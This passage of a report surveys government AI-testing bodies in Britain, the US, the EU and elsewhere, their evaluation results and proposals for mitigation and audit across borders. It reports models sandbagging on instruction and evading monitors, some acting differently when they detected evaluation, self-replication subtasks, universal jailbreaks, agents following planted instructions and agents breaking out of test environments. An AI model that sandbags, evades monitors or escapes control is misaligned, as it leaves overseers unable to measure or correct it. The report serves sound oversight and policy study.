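# Government reports on frontier AI and the coordination of risk mitigation and audit across borders

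## Frontier AI and the public bodies that assess it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the agents built on them. A few companies develop these models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the West and Z.ai and DeepSeek in China. Since 2023, governments have set up public bodies to find out what the models can do and what harm might result, and some of these bodies publish their assessments. The companies offer their models in many countries at once, but each public body works for a single government or for the European Union, which raises the question of how countries should coordinate. They could agree on mitigations, which are measures that lower a risk, such as technical safeguards, limits on access or a pause in training. They could also agree on how independent auditors should check developers' safety claims.

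### From training to release

A frontier model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on numbers called parameters or weights. Large models have hundreds of billions of them, and no engineer sets them by hand. In pre-training, the developer has the network predict each next fragment of a vast body of text and computer code, and adjusts the weights slightly to correct its errors. This uses thousands of specialised chips and can take months. The total amount of calculation is called the training compute, and some laws use it as a rough proxy for how capable a model is likely to be. In post-training, the developer gives the model questions and tasks, scores the results, and adjusts the weights again to make high-scoring behaviour more frequent. The developer also trains the model at this stage to refuse harmful requests, which is one kind of safeguard. Connecting the model to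 tools such as a web browser or a command line makes it an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks of many steps with little human intervention.

A developer chooses a model's data, network and scoring but not its exact abilities, so it has to test the finished model to learn what it can do. The British government gave this as a reason for testing by a public body in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), published by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The paper warned that a model might unexpectedly develop abilities such as deceiving human operators or copying itself. It associated such abilities with loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system.

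Developers release models in two main ways. In a closed release, the weights stay on the developer's servers, and users send requests through an app or a programming interface. The developer can watch for misuse, block an account, add a safeguard later or withdraw the model. In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the weights. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run the model, retrain it and remove its safeguards, and nobody can recall the copies. Z.ai released its model GLM-5.2 with open weights on 16 June 2026.

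Whether a model's weights are open also affects how governments can assess it. A government can download an open-weight model and test it, though often only once it is too late to influence the release. To test a closed model before release, it needs either the developer's consent or a law that compels access. Most of the differences between the public bodies result from which of these they have.

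### Evaluation, audit and verification

An evaluation tests what a model can do or how it behaves. *Our Research Agenda*, from the AI Security Institute, Britain's testing body, describes a simple example. The institute worked with other parts of government to write requests for help with crime, such as how to run an embezzlement scheme without alerting the auditors. Staff reworded the requests many times, put them to a range of models, and had another language model grade each reply as substantial help, insubstantial help or a refusal. A high share of substantial replies suggested weak refusal training. The institute acknowledged that the exercise covered only text and used single questions with no follow-up.

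Evaluations can also underestimate what a model can do. A score depends partly on the harness, meaning the software, tools and settings around the model during the test. A model that fails a task with a bare prompt may complete it when given a command line and several attempts. In its work on cyberattacks, the AI Security Institute found that quick automated tests often failed to show the most a model could do, and it added sessions in which specialists in security and AI probe the model by hand.

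An audit is an independent check of a developer's safety claims and practices against stated criteria. For example, a company might promise to test whether each new model can help with biological weapons before letting its own staff use it. An auditor would go through the test records and access logs to establish whether the company did so each time, and whether the tests were good enough to support the promise. The audit examines the company, though model evaluations may supply part of the evidence.

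Verification means checking that a party to an agreement, whether a state or a company, is keeping it. If two governments agreed to cap the compute used in any one training run, verification would mean inspecting each other's data centres and chip records.

Official usage distinguishes less strictly between evaluation and audit. The British paper of 2023 identified outsiders' inability to "verify" the results of tests inside AI companies as a problem, which is closer to a call for audit. In the United States, two members of Congress have drafted a bill, the Great American AI Act, under which "independent verification organizations" would audit models. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, the draft would require frontier companies to have a licensed auditor but not to follow the auditor's recommendations. The difference between evaluation and audit matters because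 a government can have a very good evaluation team and still know little about whether a developer follows its own rules.

### The UK AI Security Institute

Britain founded the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025. Its task was to minimise surprise by testing advanced models, researching safety and passing information voluntarily between companies and governments. It is not a regulator. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology wrote at the outset that the institute would not declare any system safe and would not be responsible for decisions to release one. In July 2026 the Prime Minister broke up the institute's parent department and moved the institute to the centre of government (Cabinet Office, *Machinery of Government changes*, 2026).

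The AI Security Institute depends on developers' consent for access to closed models, which they have given fairly generously so far. The institute reports that it receives leading models before deployment and has privileged access to companies' development methods. It says it has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million in funding per financial year, and it has priority use of a large pool of public computing power. In October 2026, the government promised the institute an additional £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026).

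Transformer found that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic published with their mid-2026 models listed several vulnerabilities AISI had discovered, which suggests that the institute's access is real. But this access depends on the developers' goodwill, because AISI cannot compel them to hand over a model or penalize them if they decline. The public also does not see everything AISI learns. The institute withholds some of its methods and aims as too sensitive to publish, and its research agenda omits the details of its work on dual-use science, which covers help with chemical and biological weapons.

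### The US centre and its three names

The American counterpart began in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, within the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand* interpreted the change as a shift from safety towards competitiveness. In late September 2026 President Trump signed an order telling federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence", but it left the legal definition unchanged for the time being, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*. By mid-October the centre had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for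 Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

The US centre at NIST does not regulate either. Under the mandate on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page, it makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, focusing on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It also assesses the systems of foreign adversaries, and the page lists an assessment of GLM-5.2. The centre must also represent American interests abroad against foreign regulation that Washington considers burdensome, a duty that bears directly on cooperation.

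The centre tests closed models before release, and its relationships with OpenAI and Anthropic go back to the Biden administration, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. But its standing is weaker than this suggests. In April 2026 the White House removed a new director within days of his appointment, and in June officials told the centre to stop publishing its model assessments. When the Commerce Department used export controls that year to restrict two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, the centre seems to have tested one of them only days earlier, and Transformer judged that its evaluations had little influence on the outcome. The US government can therefore block a model, but the centre cannot, and the officials who can do so don't have to consult it.

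In November the Associated Press reported that the US centre for AI safety had no permanent leader and that its officials had been told to report informally to the White House. The article, published by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), relied on two anonymous former officials. Critics of the arrangement feared that political staff might alter or mute findings to suit the industry, while others thought that closeness to the president could bring the centre more influence and money.

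CAISI is certainly short of money. The Associated Press put its budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of AISI's. Transformer had reported a smaller gap in July, with AISI receiving almost six times CAISI's funding and employing more than three times its staff. The funding ratios differ because Transformer included half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, which brought CAISI's total to about $15 million for the year. Both ratios fit AISI's older figure of £66 million, so they probably leave out the money that the Treasury announced in October. A bill before the House would give CAISI $20 million a year, though its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, told a hearing that it needed closer to $100 million, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

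### The EU AI Office

Unlike the other large bodies, the European Commission's AI Office is a regulator. It enforces the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, which bind any company that places such a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Providers of the most advanced models must address risks of large-scale harm, including loss of control, cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents. These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission gained the power to enforce them only on 2 August 2026. The office can now request technical documents, run its own evaluations, demand corrections and impose fines (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026).

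Under Article 91 of the Act, the Commission can send a provider a formal request for information, with a deadline and a warning that false or incomplete answers may bring a fine. If the answers are insufficient, it can demand access to the model and conduct its own evaluation under Article 92. Under Article 93, it can then order changes or have the model withdrawn from the EU market. The office took the first of these steps on 29 August 2026. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, it asked some providers, which the Commission did not name, about the security of their models, independent external evaluations and monitoring after release. These questions concern the company's conduct as well as the model's abilities, and they bring the office's work closer to audit than that of either AISI or the US centre.

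The AI Office may not have enough staff for the work. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counted 36 staff in the unit that evaluates models, roughly a third of the technical staff that AISI reports. The whole office has about 145 employees, according to a Commission official quoted in Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis*. A researcher quoted in the same article thought that supervising the most powerful models alone would probably take more than 150 people. Rigid EU salaries slow hiring, and the US centre has similar trouble because the experts it needs can earn far more in industry. The AI Office can, however, draw on a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, which had held its first meeting by the time enforcement began, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants and high-risk AI*.

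### Institutes in Asia, Canada and Australia

Six other governments have founded institutes broadly similar to Britain's, and none of these institutes is a regulator. Japan opened its AI Safety Institute in February 2024 within the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body that already dealt with software and cybersecurity. In May 2024, Singapore gave the role to an existing research centre at Nanyang Technological University. Korea opened its institute in November 2024 within a state electronics research laboratory.

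Canada launched its own institute in the same month with C$50 million over five years, a small sum compared with AISI's funding. The Canadian AI Safety Institute is also abbreviated CAISI, which has caused some confusion with the American centre. India announced an institute in January 2025 and chose to spread the work over universities and other partners instead of building one central laboratory. Australia was the last to announce one, in November 2025. Most of these bodies, along with the British, American and European ones, belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science and run joint tests through it.

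### The summits, 2023 to 2026

Many of these institutes grew out of a series of international meetings. Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration on the risks of frontier AI. Countries at the summit also backed a scientific report on the evidence, chaired by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and since published as the *International AI Safety Report*. In Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks, and ten countries and the EU agreed to link their institutes, which led to the Network later that year. The Paris meeting of February 2025 dropped the word "safety" from its title and gave more attention to investment, jobs and public benefit. The United States and Britain both declined to sign its closing statement.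 India hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, the first of the series in a developing country, and its programme emphasised access to AI and its use in development.

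## What national governments have published

Government publications on frontier AI include test results, lists of policy proposals and warnings only a few pages long. Their weight as evidence depends partly on whether a testing body, a ministry or a committee of legislators wrote them, what access the writers had to the models, whether they ran tests or compiled what others had found, and whether they recommend action. Writers who want a new law have a reason to pick the most alarming evidence. When a report makes no recommendations, readers have to work out what its results mean for policy.

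In Britain, a ministry, a testing institute and a parliamentary committee all published reports on much the same risks between October 2023 and November 2026. The answers to the four questions differ for each body.

### Britain's starting point in 2023

In October 2023, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published a discussion paper, *Frontier AI: capabilities and risks*, to inform the Bletchley Park summit a week later. Officials compiled it from existing research because the AI Safety Institute did not yet exist to run tests. The paper grouped the dangers under harm to society, deliberate misuse and loss of control, and reported that experts disagreed about how likely loss of control was. It proposed no rules.

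Rishi Sunak, then Prime Minister, took a similar line the same week in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023). He told the public not to lose sleep over the most extreme risks, which some experts thought would never materialise, but argued that leaders had to take them seriously because the consequences would be grave. He also pointed out that only the organisations developing AI were testing its safety. At this stage the government's argument for testing rested on possible harms and the lack of independent evidence, and nobody in government had yet measured a dangerous capability and published the result.

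### What the AI Security Institute measured

The AI Security Institute (AISI) improved the public evidence a good deal in December 2025 with its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which brings together two years of its results. The report draws on research into more than 30 systems and focuses on models released between 2022 and October 2025. AISI accessed the models through a programming interface, in some cases before release or with different safeguards from those on the public version. It presented the results as a snapshot and warned against reading them as a forecast. DIGIT noted that AISI did not intend to make policy recommendations.

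In the government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, Jade Leung called the report the most robust public evidence so far from a government body. Leung was AISI's chief technology officer and the Prime Minister's AI adviser, so she was judging her own institute's work. Outsiders would find it hard to check her judgement because AISI did not name the models and withheld details of its riskiest tasks.

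AISI normally gave each model ten attempts at each task and averaged the success rates across tasks. Its charts plot the best result achieved by each date, so they show the progress of the leading models, and a typical model would do worse.

In cybersecurity, AISI sorted tasks by the experience a person would need to complete them. In late 2023, models succeeded on fewer than 9% of attempts at apprentice-level tasks. Two years later, the best models succeeded on about half, and in 2025 AISI tested the first model that could complete any expert-level tasks, which typically require more than ten years of experience. AISI estimated that the length of cybersecurity tasks models could complete was doubling roughly every eight months, and has since shortened that estimate. In software engineering, the success rate on tasks that would take a person at least an hour rose from under 5% in late 2023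 to over 40% by mid-2025.

The harness, meaning the instructions and tools around a model, made a large difference to the cyber scores. AISI staff spent two weeks improving the harness for one leading model, and its success rate rose by nearly 10 percentage points without any change to the model itself. The best harness could reach a 25% success rate with about 13% of the processing that the original needed. AISI acknowledged that it does not always do such work, often lacks permission to retrain a model, and does not give models the maximum computing time. All three limitations would make models look weaker than they are.

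#### Biology and chemistry

AISI wrote more than 280 open-ended questions in each of biology and chemistry and had specialists, mostly with PhDs, answer them for comparison. Models first beat the biologists in early 2024. The biologists averaged 38%, and by 2025 the best models scored up to 60% higher in relative terms, which would put their score at about 61%, still with many wrong answers. On questions about troubleshooting experiments, experts scored 44% and the best models scored almost 90% higher, or a little over 80%.

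Because good exam answers may not help anyone in a laboratory, AISI asked models for step-by-step laboratory instructions, scored the instructions for feasibility on a ten-point scale, and had some of them carried out in a real laboratory. Models began to produce feasible instructions in late 2024. AISI also compared non-experts who used frontier models with others who had only the internet. Both groups wrote instructions for recovering a virus, and the odds of writing a feasible set were 4.7 times higher with a model (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Odds differ from probabilities, so if one in ten of the internet group had succeeded, for example, about one in three of the model group would have.

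Writing instructions is only part of the work. AISI reported from internal studies that novices could succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help, and that those who consulted it more were more likely to succeed. The second finding doesn't show that consulting the model more caused the success, because diligent people may both ask more questions and work more carefully. Models could find the DNA sequences needed for a plasmid, a small ring of DNA used in genetic engineering, but struggled to put the pieces together in the right order. The results support the claim that models give amateurs useful help with biology, but they do not establish how many more people could now produce a weapon.

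#### Evading control

AISI tested for two abilities that a model would need to escape human control. One is self-replication, in which a model copies itself to new computers. AISI broke this into smaller tasks, such as buying computing power or passing banks' identity checks. On 11 such tasks, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models exceeded 60%. They did best at the early steps of obtaining money and computing power, and worse at installing themselves on a new machine and staying there. All the tasks were simplified, and AISI judged that models were unlikely to complete the whole sequence in the real world.

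The other ability is sandbagging, meaning deliberate underperformance on a test. A model that could do this well would make AISI's other figures unreliable. Models could sandbag when told to, sometimes subtly enough to evade automated monitors. To check for unprompted sandbagging, AISI used a monitor to search over 2,700 records of past tests for reasoning about an intention to underperform. It found none, although a few models detected that they were being evaluated and acted differently. AISI accepted that its monitor could have missed sandbagging that did not appear in a model's written reasoning.

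The House of Lords Library described loss of control as a risk that both the current and previous governments had acknowledged, despite high uncertainty about its likelihood, nature and timing. AISI's tests reduce that uncertainty only a little, because they measure whether models have some of the skills that loss of control would require but provide little evidence on whether a model would use them.

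#### The 40-fold improvement in safeguards

AISI's experts tested models' safeguards by posing as attackers and looking for universal jailbreaks, which are methods that defeat the safeguards across a wide range of harmful requests. An expert needed ten minutes to find and apply an already public weakness in one leading system, but needed more than seven hours and had to invent a new method for another released six months later. The government's publicised figure of a roughly 40-fold improvement comes from this comparison.

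The figure is real, but it compares only two systems on one subject, biological misuse, which companies defend more heavily than most, and it measures only a specialist's time. AISI found that some other recent systems could be broken with basic, widely available jailbreaks, and that well-defended systems were often much easier to break on other subjects. It has found a universal jailbreak for every system it has tested.

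AISI concluded that a model's resistance to attack depended mostly on how much effort the company put into its defences. In data from a public competition to attack AI agents, the model's capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in resistance. This may be the report's most useful result for policy, because regulators can demand effort. Such a demand would help much less with open-weight models, whose safeguards users can remove.

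#### Effects on the public

AISI also ran experiments in which people discussed political issues with a model. Larger models changed more minds, and training a model specifically to persuade had a greater effect than making it larger. The techniques that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. But when AISI compared people who used a chatbot to research political questions with people who used internet search, both groups gained accurate beliefs and dropped false ones to almost the same extent. Models had become more persuasive without a measurable increase in misinformed voters, which is a good reason not to assume that harm rises with capability scores.

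### Later results from the same institute

Some of the Trends Report's more reassuring findings soon went out of date. In 2025 AISI reported that models still struggled in cyber ranges, simulated networks that an attacker has to work through in many stages. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had completed both ranges that AISI used by May 2026. It finished a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network in six of ten attempts, and an attack on a simulated industrial control system, which no model had solved before, in three of ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the corporate attack in three of ten attempts.

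Both models completed even the longest of AISI's shorter tasks nearly every time, so these tasks could measure little further progress. AISI cautioned against treating any single benchmark as precise and said its evidence could not show how the models would perform against defended company systems. The ranges have no active defenders, while a real network may have people watching for intruders and shutting them out, so a six-in-ten success rate in the range would probably be lower in practice.

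In April 2026, while that uncertainty remained, two ministers published *AI cyber threats*, an open letter to business leaders (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026). Liz Kendall, the technology secretary, and Dan Jarvis, a Cabinet Office minister, wrote that new models were becoming capable of work that had previously required rare expertise, such as finding weaknesses. The letter shows how quickly test results can become official advice, though it adds no measurements to AISI's.

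The gap between closed and open-weight models has also narrowed. For the Trends Report, the AI Security Institute (AISI) relied on outside data that put the gap in general capability at four to eight months. AISI has since run its own tests on cyber tasks and found that the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap on these tasks was six to ten months through most of 2025.

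The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* explains how AISI reached this range. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. In the simulated corporate network, it matched only the older Opus 4.5, a gap of about seven months. AISI gave the second result less weight because it involved fewer scenarios, and because a model might fail there if it cannot plan over a long attack, even if it has the hacking skill. AISI also suspected that it had slightly underrated the open models because it had not tuned its harness for them.

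AISI thinks strong safeguards on the leading models can give defenders time to prepare. It does not think they can keep a dangerous capability out of the wrong hands forever, because the cost of building a model with a given ability has historically fallen quickly. If an open-weight model with removable safeguards arrives four to seven months after the leading models, defenders have about that long to prepare for cyberattacks. AISI's figures may not apply to biology, which the study did not cover.

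AISI's published trends may also leave out some of the newest models. AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* repeated a September 2026 Financial Times report that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute. If the report was right, AISI already lacks evidence about a leading developer's newest system because it relies on developers' consent.

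### The institute's warning of November 2026

AISI's directors went beyond the institute's measurements in a four-page letter dated 29 November 2026, giving their view of where the technology was heading (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). Burnham had the letter published the next day, when he gave evidence to the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question the Prime Minister.

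According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, the directors believed that AI capabilities could, on the current course, advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, though they remained "highly uncertain". They were concerned that AI companies increasingly use AI to build their next models. They thought this had brought recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable AI systems with little or no human involvement, much closer in recent months. They also wrote that current safety techniques had significant limitations and that no reliable evidence showed the techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

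*British PM to create AI committee*, a UA.News summary of a Politico article, also reported that signs of recursive self-improvement might appear only once the process had begun. If so, governments cannot safely wait for clear proof. However, the same reasoning would justify precautions against a process that never starts, so it does not show how burdensome those precautions should be.

AISI's evidence supports some of the letter's claims better than others. Its tests had directly shown the limits of current safeguards. AISI is also well placed to report that reliable evidence about future systems is lacking, because it sees more of the developers' methods than most outsiders do. The claim that capabilities could advance faster than the means of controlling them is a forecast of the kind AISI had declined to make a year earlier. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill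 et al., 2026), which AISI published days after the letter, gives that forecast some support. Drawing on pre-release tests of frontier models, it found that many of the properties that allow people to monitor AI agents were weakening, some faster than expected.

Burnham read the directors' qualification aloud to the MPs, but his office left it out of the announcement. The announcement, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), quotes him saying the world "is approaching a dangerous tipping point". He called for international agreement that people can understand and override AI, that developers are open about risks, that independent experts can check how developers manage them, and that AI serves the public good. He also offered AISI's expertise to other countries and said the institute would publish details of new international standards for discussion before the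 next G20 meeting.

Burnham also had in mind a cyberattack that had forced the Department for Work and Pensions to take some services offline a week earlier. He thought its speed and nature suggested the use of AI tools, though the investigation was not complete. According to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, the National Cyber Security Centre received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. Part of that rise could come from investigators getting better at recognising AI or victims becoming more willing to report attacks.

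### The Commons committee's ten gaps

*Guardrails for growth* (2026) makes the most detailed British case for new powers. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published it on 18 November. The committee has eleven MPs from three parties, seven of them from Labour, the governing party. It scrutinises a government department and its public bodies, but it does not speak for the government, which can reject its recommendations.

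The committee took evidence from witnesses and drew on published work, but ran no tests. Its main conclusion, that the most capable models already "are advancing faster than our ability to manage the risks", was firmer than AISI's. Eleven days later, AISI's directors wrote only that capabilities could outpace oversight and control, and they were highly uncertain even of that. The committee cited witnesses' answers to support its claim. It also pointed to recent incidents in which AI agents had broken out of test environments, entered government systems and bypassed safeguards. These incidents show that controls have failed in particular cases, but they don't show that capabilities are outpacing control in general.

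The committee's account of British law does not depend on that disputed comparison. It identified ten gaps:

1. The law does not define the harms to prevent or the level of risk to accept.
2. No statute gives public bodies the power to obtain access to models.
3. Nobody independently verifies developers' safety claims.
4. Controls on training, containment and the use of models inside companies before release are insufficient.
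5. Developers do not have to produce evidence of safety before release.
6. Developers have no general duty to report incidents.
7. The government lacks powers to restrict or halt a model's deployment.
8. Safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse are insufficient.
9. Arrangements for liability and redress are inadequate.
10. Whistleblowers have too little protection.

Several of these gaps exist because AISI relies on companies to cooperate voluntarily. The committee praised the institute but pointed out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access before release, disclosure of incidents, or any action when the institute and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. Anthropic's reported decision to withhold a model illustrates the access problem. Stuart Harvey, the head of a data company, told ITPro that Britain should consider making transparency a condition of operating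 in the country, so that it would not need the laboratories' permission.

The concern about irreversible release is mainly about open-weight models, and AISI's findings support it well, since such a model can be only months behind the frontier. AISI's published results less directly support the case for verifying safety claims or controlling what happens inside companies, because they describe models and not the companies' conduct. On these points the committee argued from principle that decisions about acceptable risk must rest with a government accountable to Parliament, and that a government cannot make them well if it knows only what companies choose to disclose.

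To fill the gaps, the committee proposed combining five approaches:

- targeted laws against known risks;
- a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm;
- digital rights with remedies for the public;
- criminal penalties for misusing models to cause harm;
- an international convention on AI safety.

It thought that each would fall short alone and asked the government to explain how existing and new laws would fit together.

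The committee cited estimates from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, that AI could raise annual growth in British labour productivity by 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points, worth up to £38 billion a year in extra output. It argued that Britain would get these gains only if people trusted AI, and that managing the risks better would increase their trust. The argument is plausible, but it depends on how people respond to regulation. A duty that delayed useful products by a year would do some harm even if it also raised trust.

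A British law would also have limited reach because, as the committee acknowledged, most leading models come from companies based in the United States or China. The committee expected cheap Chinese open-weight models in particular to spread through the economy. Britain could set conditions on companies that sell there, but it could not easily inspect training in California or recall a model published in Beijing. The committee described its proposals as mainly domestic and opened a separate call for evidence on a global convention.

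### American tests and policy papers

The US centre has also published measurements, but to compare American and Chinese models. In September 2025 the centre, then called CAISI, tested three of DeepSeek's open-weight models and four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The best American model did better on almost every benchmark, with the widest margins in software engineering and cybersecurity.

CAISI also tested the models' safeguards. When testers applied a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. In a simulated setting, agents built on the DeepSeek model were on average 12 times more likely than those built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions that testers had planted. These results are useful for choosing a model, but the 8% does not mean that the American safeguards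 would hold against a determined expert. CAISI used a known technique, whereas AISI's specialists, who could spend hours inventing a new one, eventually broke every system they tried.

The comparison also suited American industrial policy. Two months earlier the White House had published *America's AI Action Plan*, whose central aim was to win a technological race. But the plan also acknowledged that people understand the inner workings of frontier systems poorly, warned that the most powerful models might soon create new dangers in cyberattacks and weapons, and gave CAISI the task of evaluating such models with their developers. Britain and the United States thus agreed on many of the subjects to test but disagreed about what governments should do with the results.

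The disagreement had widened by 2026. President Trump favoured a voluntary arrangement under which developers let US intelligence agencies screen frontier models before release, and he signed orders to limit regulation by the states, according to TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026). In September he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* contrasted this remark with Burnham's appeal. Screening by intelligence agencies may produce very good evidence, but the public and other governments are unlikely to see much of it. Officials had already told the US centre in June to stop publishing its assessments, so what the US government has published may reflect little of what it knows.

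A fuller American argument for outside checks came from California. After Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an AI safety bill in 2024, he asked a group of experts for advice, and they published the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025. They compiled existing research on AI but tested no models themselves. They also drew lessons from industries such as tobacco, where companies had known more about the dangers of their products than they told the public. The experts judged that the evidence on weapons risks and loss of control had grown in the three months since their draft. They recommended greater transparency, third-party assessment, reporting of harmful incidents and protection for whistleblowers, but did not endorse any particular bill. Their proposals overlap heavily with the British committee's list.

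### China, the European Union and India

China's main public document on these risks is the *AI Safety Governance Framework*, which a national standards committee for cybersecurity issued in 2024 and updated with a second version in September 2025. The framework lists types of risk and recommends technical and administrative measures for each, but gives no test results. The risks include help with cyberattacks, the spread of knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and AI systems escaping human control. The second version made preventing this loss of control one of its principles.

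The framework shows that Chinese officials publicly raised loss of control before Burnham's warning, but not how likely they think it is or how well Chinese companies follow the advice. It contains no measurements, so a foreign reader cannot use it to compare the risk of a particular Chinese model with AISI's figures. The British and American tests of open-weight Chinese models are more informative for that purpose.

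The European Union has put more effort into rules than into published findings. In July 2025 the Commission published a code of practice, drafted by independent experts, to help companies comply with the EU AI Act. The code has developers of the most advanced models assess the risk of harmful manipulation, in addition to the weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control that the Act's rules cover. Developers produce the assessments themselves and send them to the AI Office, which may therefore come to hold a large body of evidence, most of it confidential.

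In guidelines of November 2025, advisers to India's government concluded that the country did not need a separate AI act, given their assessment of the risks at the time, and that existing laws could deal with many harms. They did recommend a national system for recording AI incidents. Their position on the need for law differs from that of the British and Californian documents, which shows that governments can accept that frontier AI carries risks and still disagree about whether those risks call for new powers.

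### Comparing the findings

The table lists the main British, American and Chinese publications. AISI's tests and letter share a row, as do the two documents from Washington.

| Source | Misuse and safeguards | Cyber | Biology | Loss of control | Remedies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute, 2025–26 | Measured: universal jailbreaks for every system, but some now take hours | Measured: two simulated networks defeated by May 2026 | Measured: models outscore experts and help novices write feasible instructions | Measured some of the skills required; warned in 2026, with high uncertainty | None in the Trends Report |
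| Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, 2026 | Compiled: incidents and witness evidence | Compiled: AI finds weaknesses that defenders must then fix | Cited MI5 on rogue actors' interest in weapons | Named as a risk that may outpace management | Ten gaps to fill, five combined approaches |
| CAISI and the White House, 2025 | Measured: DeepSeek far easier to misuse than American models | Measured: American models ahead | Named as a weapons risk in the Action Plan | Poor understanding of models acknowledged | Government evaluation with developers' consent |
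| California experts, 2025 | Compiled | Compiled | Compiled: evidence growing | Compiled: evidence growing | Transparency, outside assessment, incident reports, whistleblower protection |
| China's standards committee, 2025 | Listed | Listed | Listed | Listed, with prevention as a principle | Technical and administrative measures |

The reports overlap most on which dangers deserve attention. All of them raise concerns about cyberattacks and biological weapons, and the British and Chinese reports both name loss of control, although their governments are rivals in most other matters. Officials read the same research, attend the same summits and often cite the same few tests, so this agreement should not count as several independent confirmations. A risk can appear on every government's list without anyone having measured it.

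The measurements are strongest for cyber tasks and scientific knowledge, where a tester can mark an answer right or wrong. They are much weaker for loss of control, the subject of the most serious warnings. AISI can count how often a model buys computing power in a simulation, but it has no comparable test of whether a future model would try to, or whether its developers would notice in time.

The cases for mitigation and audit also rest on different kinds of evidence. AISI has shown that models can do dangerous things and that safeguards improve measurably when companies put more effort into them, which is a fairly direct argument for requiring more effort. None of the documents in the table contains the results of a systematic audit of whether developers keep their safety promises. The committee and the Californian experts inferred the need for one from the public's lack of information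 and from the behaviour of other industries. The inference is reasonable, but governments have not yet published evidence of how often developers' safety claims are wrong.

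## Judging how fast capabilities grow and what follows from it

In their warnings, the Commons committee and AISI's directors compare how fast models gain abilities with how fast people gain the means to control them. Only the growth in abilities has a widely used measure, the time horizon, which is the length of the tasks a model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long they take skilled humans. Much of the case for acting soon therefore depends on how researchers measure time horizons and what a longer one means outside the test.

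### How researchers measure a time horizon

The measure comes from METR, a research non-profit, and *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. The tasks mostly come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can mark the answers. METR first finds out how long each task takes a person. For most tasks, it pays skilled professionals, with about five years of relevant experience on average, to work as fast as they can. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which one very slow attempt distorts less than it would an ordinary average. Next, METR gives the model a harness and six attempts at each task, checks the attempts for cheating, and fits a curve to the results.

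The curve gives the probability P that a model completes a task that takes a person time t:

P = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here h is the 50% time horizon, the task length t at which P is one-half, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is h divided by 4^(1/b), which is a quarter of h if b is 1 but a sixteenth if b is 0.5. A model can therefore have a long 50% horizon and a very short one at the reliability an employer would want.

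A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long a model can work alone, and agents usually finish much faster than people. The odds of success also vary among tasks of similar length, rather than being even on each one. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR also warns that its task times apply to someone new to a project, such as a freelance contractor. An employee who already knew the code would often need less time.

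### METR's series for software tasks

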